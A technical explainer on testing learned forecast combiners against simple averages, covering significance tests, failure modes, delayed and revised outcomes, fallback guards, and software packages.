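Dudek's data would suit a direct test because they include 16 forecasters of very different quality and a full year of hourly forecasts for each country. Arbiters could use hour, weekday and temperature to learn when each model tends to fail. The test would need to limit combiners to outcomes known the day before and use an equal average of the better half of the pool as the baseline.

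## Testing a combiner and keeping it in use

Published comparisons disagree, so anyone who wants to replace a plain average with a learned combiner should test both on their own series. A sound procedure is:

1. Set aside the last few windows of the history before fitting anything. Don't use them to train forecasters, fit weights or choose a penalty.
2. Choose the combiner and all its settings on the earlier windows.
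3. On the final windows, score the combiner against the mean, the median, a trimmed mean and the single model that did best on the earlier windows. An equal average of the better half of the pool is a harder baseline to beat and worth adding.
4. For each series, divide the combiner's error by each baseline's. Report the geometric average of these ratios, the share of series that improved and the worst deterioration.
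5. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter.
6. Use the combiner only if it beats the strongest baseline. Otherwise keep that baseline.

The measures in step 4 can disagree. If the error ratios on five series are 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.22, the combiner reduced the error on 80% of the series, but the geometric average of the ratios is 1.00.

Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreements on real data in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. They combined each forecaster's original forecasts with two corrected versions, one using a static correction that stays fixed after fitting and the other an online correction that keeps learning from new errors. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the original forecaster, over 28 dataset-forecaster pairs.

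| Method | Average change | Pairs improved | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all three | −1.54% | 24 | +9.06% |
| Static correction alone | −2.24% | 28 | −0.09% |
| Combination with learned weights | −3.99% | 25 | +0.15% |

Equal weights did worst on a series of exchange rates, where the online correction alone raised the error by 65%. The learned weights reduced the error most on average, but a user who can't accept any increase in error might prefer the static correction.

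### Testing for a real difference on one series

The Diebold–Mariano test estimates whether the average difference between two forecasts' losses could be due to chance. Let dₜ be the baseline's squared error at date t minus the combiner's. For forecasts h steps ahead, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √( [g₀ + 2(g₁ + … + gₕ₋₁)] / n )

where d̄ is the average of the n differences, g₀ is their variance and gₖ is the covariance between differences k dates apart. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. With few test dates, the usual correction, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies, multiplies DM by

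√( [n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n )

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The covariances matter because long-horizon forecasts overlap. Suppose a forecaster issues a 24-hour-ahead forecast every hour for 30 days, and the 720 loss differences have an average of 0.1 and a variance of 1. Without the covariances, DM is 2.7, which looks significant. If the correlation between differences falls linearly to zero at a lag of 24 hours, the bracket in the formula is 24 instead of 1, and DM is 0.55. The 720 forecasts carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. If the forecaster instead issues a whole day's path once a day, a simple approach is to average the loss over each path and test the daily averages.

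Stronger dependence can make the test unreliable. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test loses power as the differences become more persistent, and that beyond some point it rejects equal accuracy even when the forecasts are equally good. Crude baselines often cause this because their errors stay high or low for long periods. In the paper's example, a simple model of euro-area inflation was more accurate at short horizons than a constant forecast of 2%, but the test couldn't confirm it. Coroneo and Iacone suggest checking beforehand whether the differences behave like a random walk.

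With few test dates, the estimate of the denominator is noisy. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, use a version of the test that allows for this noise and keeps the false positive rate correct in small samples. One form, with ten degrees of freedom, raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.23.

The average difference can also hide changes over time. If the combiner is better for six months and equally worse for the next six, the average is zero. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes the fluctuation test of Giacomini and Rossi, which checks for differences within parts of the sample. The test has more power than Diebold–Mariano when the difference is temporary and less when it is constant.

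When testing forecasts of extreme outcomes, the number of misses matters more than the number of dates. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) simulated 250 forecasts of intervals that outcomes should miss 1% of the time, and the test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples. When misses are rare, the scores depend mostly on width, so the test can favour an interval that is too narrow.

Testing many combiners makes a false positive more likely. If 20 combiners are all exactly as good as the average, we should expect one false positive from testing each at the 5% level. *Forecasting* (2020) describes how White, and later Hansen, developed tests that account for this by comparing many forecasts at once.

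A small gain takes a long test to confirm. Suppose the daily difference in squared error has a standard deviation equal to 20% of the baseline's mean squared error. An improvement of 10% is then two standard errors from zero after 16 independent days, but an improvement of 2% takes 400. It is rarely possible to confirm a gain that small on a single series, so it is better to test on many.

### Testing across repeated splits and many series

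Repeated splits of one series into training and test periods share data, so their results are not independent. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) gives the correlated t-test as the recommended method for this situation. It replaces the usual variance of the average difference, s²/n, with

s² × (1/n + test size / training size)

In the Bayesian version, the true difference has a Student's t distribution centred on the observed average, with this variance as its squared scale and n − 1 degrees of freedom. The user sets a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as −1% to +1%.

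ADE's layout has 15 splits, each training on 50% of a series and testing on the next 25%. If a combiner's error is 2% lower on average and the differences across splits have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, treating the splits as independent gives an 89% probability that the combiner is better by more than 1%. The correlated test gives 67%, with 23% for practical equivalence (a difference of at most 1%) and 10% for the combiner being worse by more than 1%. The test's correction for correlation is only approximate for forecasting, where training periods may grow and neighbouring test periods overlap.

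To compare a combiner with a rival across many series, the Bayesian sign test counts the series on which the combiner is better, equivalent (a draw) or worse, and calculates the probability that each result is the most common. The test suits Cerqueira and colleagues' results because they counted differences within 1% as draws. With one extra draw added as a weak prior, ADE's 13 wins, 45 draws and 4 losses against the trimmed average make a draw almost certain to be the most common result. Its 34 wins, 16 draws and 12 losses against random-forest stacking give a 99% probability that an ADE win is the most common result.

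The sign test ignores the size of the differences, while the signed-rank test uses their ranks. With many datasets, however, even a trivial difference can easily be significant in the signed-rank test unless the test includes a region of practical equivalence. *Time for a change* (2016) compares two classifiers, and a signed-rank test without this region clearly favoured one of them. With the region, the test gave a 90% probability that this classifier was better and a 10% probability that the two were practically equivalent.

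These tests assume that the series are independent. Kim and colleagues had 28 pairs from only seven datasets, so they repeated their test of average ranks with one result per dataset. Only the difference between the combination and the original forecaster remained significant.

### How combiners fail

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A large gain in validation and none in the final test | Find the data that weren't available at forecast time, rebuild the training table and test on new windows |
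| Unstable weights | Signs flip, or weights move a lot, on refitting | Pool similar series, require non-negative weights or shrink harder towards equal weights |
| Arbiters without skill | Predicted errors don't rank the forecasters | Add better features, or average the committee equally |
| Changed pool | The error jumps after someone adds, removes or retrains a forecaster | Recreate past forecasts with the new pool and refit; use equal weights until then |
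| Drift | The error rises steadily relative to the plain average's | Refit on recent data, forget old data faster or shrink towards equal weights |

**Leakage.** Some loss of accuracy between validation and the final test is normal, because the chosen combiner's validation score was partly luck. Leakage is the likelier explanation when a large validation gain disappears completely. Once someone has used the final test windows to find a mistake, those windows are no longer unseen, so a fair retest needs new data.

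Unstable weights do little harm while the base forecasts stay close together, so it is best to compare the combined forecasts from successive fits as well as the weights. If one fit gives two forecasters weights of 1.2 and −0.2 and the next gives 0.3 and 0.7, the combined forecasts differ by 3.6 GW when the base forecasts are 60 and 64 GW. Moving both sets of weights halfway to equal weights halves that gap. If equal weights do best on the validation windows, the plain average is the right choice.

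An arbiter has to predict a forecaster's error more accurately than a constant equal to that forecaster's average past error. One check is to shuffle each arbiter's predictions across dates and recalculate the combined forecasts. If their error doesn't rise, the arbiters add nothing beyond fixed weights.

A forecaster's errors can be hard to predict. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression to predict a forecaster's average signed error over the next 96 steps from statistics of the input window. On all five datasets, the regression did worse than always predicting the training average, even though each dataset's errors were related to earlier errors, strongly so on the weather data. Arbiters predict the size of errors instead, so this result is only a warning about relying on window features.

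A forecaster that keeps learning can change the pool without anyone noticing. When Kim and colleagues added a fast-learning fourth forecaster, the combination became worse than every one of its members on one dataset. The weights depended on forecasts that an earlier version of the new forecaster had made 96 steps before. Slowing its learning tenfold removed the problem, but they chose the slower rate after seeing the test results.

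### Late outcomes, refitting and a fallback

A live combiner can learn only from forecasts whose outcomes have arrived. It should store each base forecast as issued, because recalculating it later with an updated model gives a different error. Test results can be far too optimistic if the test ignores the delay before outcomes arrive. PETSA, a method that adjusts a forecaster during use, reduced the squared error on exchange rates by 19.9% when it could learn from partly observed 96-step periods, but by 3.3% when Kim and colleagues made it wait for the whole period.

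More data alone is seldom a reason to refit often. If ten free weights have already been fitted to 1,000 independent errors, adding 100 more reduces the combined forecast's error variance by only about 0.1%. Drift is a stronger reason, and replaying the validation period with daily, weekly and monthly refits shows whether frequent updates help. ADE's experiments suggest that the forecasters and arbiters are worth retraining together. An online rule can update its weights whenever new outcomes arrive.

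A guard limits the damage from a bad combiner by calculating the plain average alongside it and switching to the average when the combiner's recent error is too much higher. With the daily variation assumed above, a combiner whose squared error is truly 2% lower than the average's has a 13% chance of looking more than 5% worse over ten days, and a 3% chance over 30. If drift then makes it 15% worse, its error over a 30-day window will reach the 5% threshold after about 12 days on average, plus any delay in the outcomes. Daily checks raise the total risk of a false alarm, so the threshold should be chosen by replaying past data. Returning to the combiner should require stronger evidence than leaving it, or the system may keep switching back and forth.

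If the combined forecast is far outside the range of the base forecasts, the system should respond immediately, for example by replacing it with their median for that date.

### Limiting the worst case

Kim and colleagues designed their September 2026 method to correct forecasts from models that users can't retrain, without making those forecasts much worse. They combined the original forecast and its two corrected versions by exponential weighting, and updated the weights using only losses from forecasts whose full 96-step outcomes had arrived. They set the starting weights by running the same updates on a separate part of the history before the test.

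Four of the seven datasets covered electricity transformers, and the other three covered weather, electricity use and exchange rates. Kim and colleagues trained two of the four forecasters, DLinear and PatchTST, on each dataset. The other two, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, were pretrained. The largest gain was 11.5%, for Chronos-Bolt on transformer data. The largest deterioration in any single run was 0.46%.

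Combining PatchTST's exchange-rate forecasts using only the online correction and equal starting weights raised the squared error by 5.8%, because no loss was available until step 96. With starting weights learned from the earlier history, the combination matched PatchTST from the first forecast. But the procedure needs enough history. With DLinear on the same data and a 192-step horizon, only 120 forecasts were left to fit the online correction, and the combination was 23% worse than DLinear.

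On exchange rates, nearly all the corrected forecasts still had a MASE above 7, which Kim and colleagues describe as far from competitive. But their MASE divides the forecast's error by the error of repeating the last value one step ahead. If exchange rates follow a random walk, repeating the last value over 96 steps would have a MASE of about 6.6. A direct comparison with that simple forecast would have shown whether the corrected forecasts were useful.

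The second test used the day-ahead demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The provisional demand figure appears within an hour and the settled figure up to three months later. The table shows the change in squared error relative to the operator's forecast.

| Zone | Average gap between provisional and settled demand | Online correction alone, provisional data | Combination, learned and scored on provisional data | Learned on provisional, scored on settled | Learned on settled data 30 days late, scored on settled |
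|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.5% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.8% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | +1.1% | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | +35.2% | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | +20.6% | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | +84.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −20.5% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | +48.2% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

On provisional data, the combination improved accuracy in every zone, including four where the online correction alone was at least 20% worse. When the same forecasts were scored on settled demand, accuracy improved in only four zones. If settled demand is 2 GW higher than provisional demand, every forecast's error shifts by 2 GW, and so does the combination's if its weights sum to one. Learning from settled data fixed the problem in every zone, even with a 30-day delay.

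A simpler correction sometimes did better. Multiplying the operator's forecast by the past ratio of settled to provisional demand for each hour of the day reduced the squared error by 82% in Italy but raised it by 66% in Denmark, where the ratio had drifted by three points. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses the Diebold–Mariano test to compare each model's real-time errors with its errors on revised data. A grid operator can run the same test before deciding which version of the data to learn from.

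Kim and colleagues combined one forecaster with corrected versions of itself, so their results don't show how well the method protects a pool of different forecasters. The method could also replace the hard switch in a guard, with the plain average and the learned combiner as its two members.

### Software

**Arbitration.** *tsensembler* (Cerqueira, 2020), the R package for ADE, has functions for updating the weights and retraining the base forecasters. Its latest release, 0.1.0, dates from October 2020, so new features are unlikely. It still works with current versions of R. In April 2026, CRAN (2026), the main archive of R packages, listed 12 clean checks and two with minor notes.

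metaforecast's *Dynamic Ensembles* documents a Python version of ADE. Like the original, it trains one model per forecaster to predict that forecaster's errors. By default it keeps every forecaster, so users who want a committee have to set its size. The function for updating ADE's weights is marked as not implemented. One variant learns from in-sample predictions, so the general version, which accepts out-of-sample forecasts, is safer.

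The R package opera, by Gaillard and Goude, combines forecasts online using ridge, exponential weighting or ML-Poly, and can update weights in blocks when outcomes arrive together. For comparison, it also calculates the plain average and the best fixed weights in hindsight. In its example, on 112 weeks of French electricity demand, ML-Poly has an RMSE of 1460, against 1480 for the best single model and 1560 for the plain average. Maintenance is slow: CRAN still carries version 1.2.0, released in December 2021 (Gaillard and Goude, 2021), and the development version, *Dralliag/opera* (Gaillard and Goude, 2024), has only reached 1.2.2. For probabilistic forecasts, Berrisch and Ziel (2026) updated their online combination package profoc in January 2026.

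**Stacking.** AutoGluon, a Python library, is the most actively maintained of these options and had reached version 1.6.3 by November 2026. Version 1.6.0 added a measure of forecast bias, which helps detect errors that all the base forecasters share. Amazon and Prior Labs support AutoGluon's development.

AutoGluon's default combiner is greedy selection with 100 rounds. *Version 1.5.0* added multi-layer stacking, automatic choices for the number of validation windows and the refitting interval, and functions that return the past forecasts and outcomes. AutoGluon's list of forecast combiners doesn't include ridge regression or arbiters, but users can pass the past forecasts and outcomes to their own. New versions can't load models trained with older ones, so each upgrade means retraining the forecasters and repeating the acceptance test.
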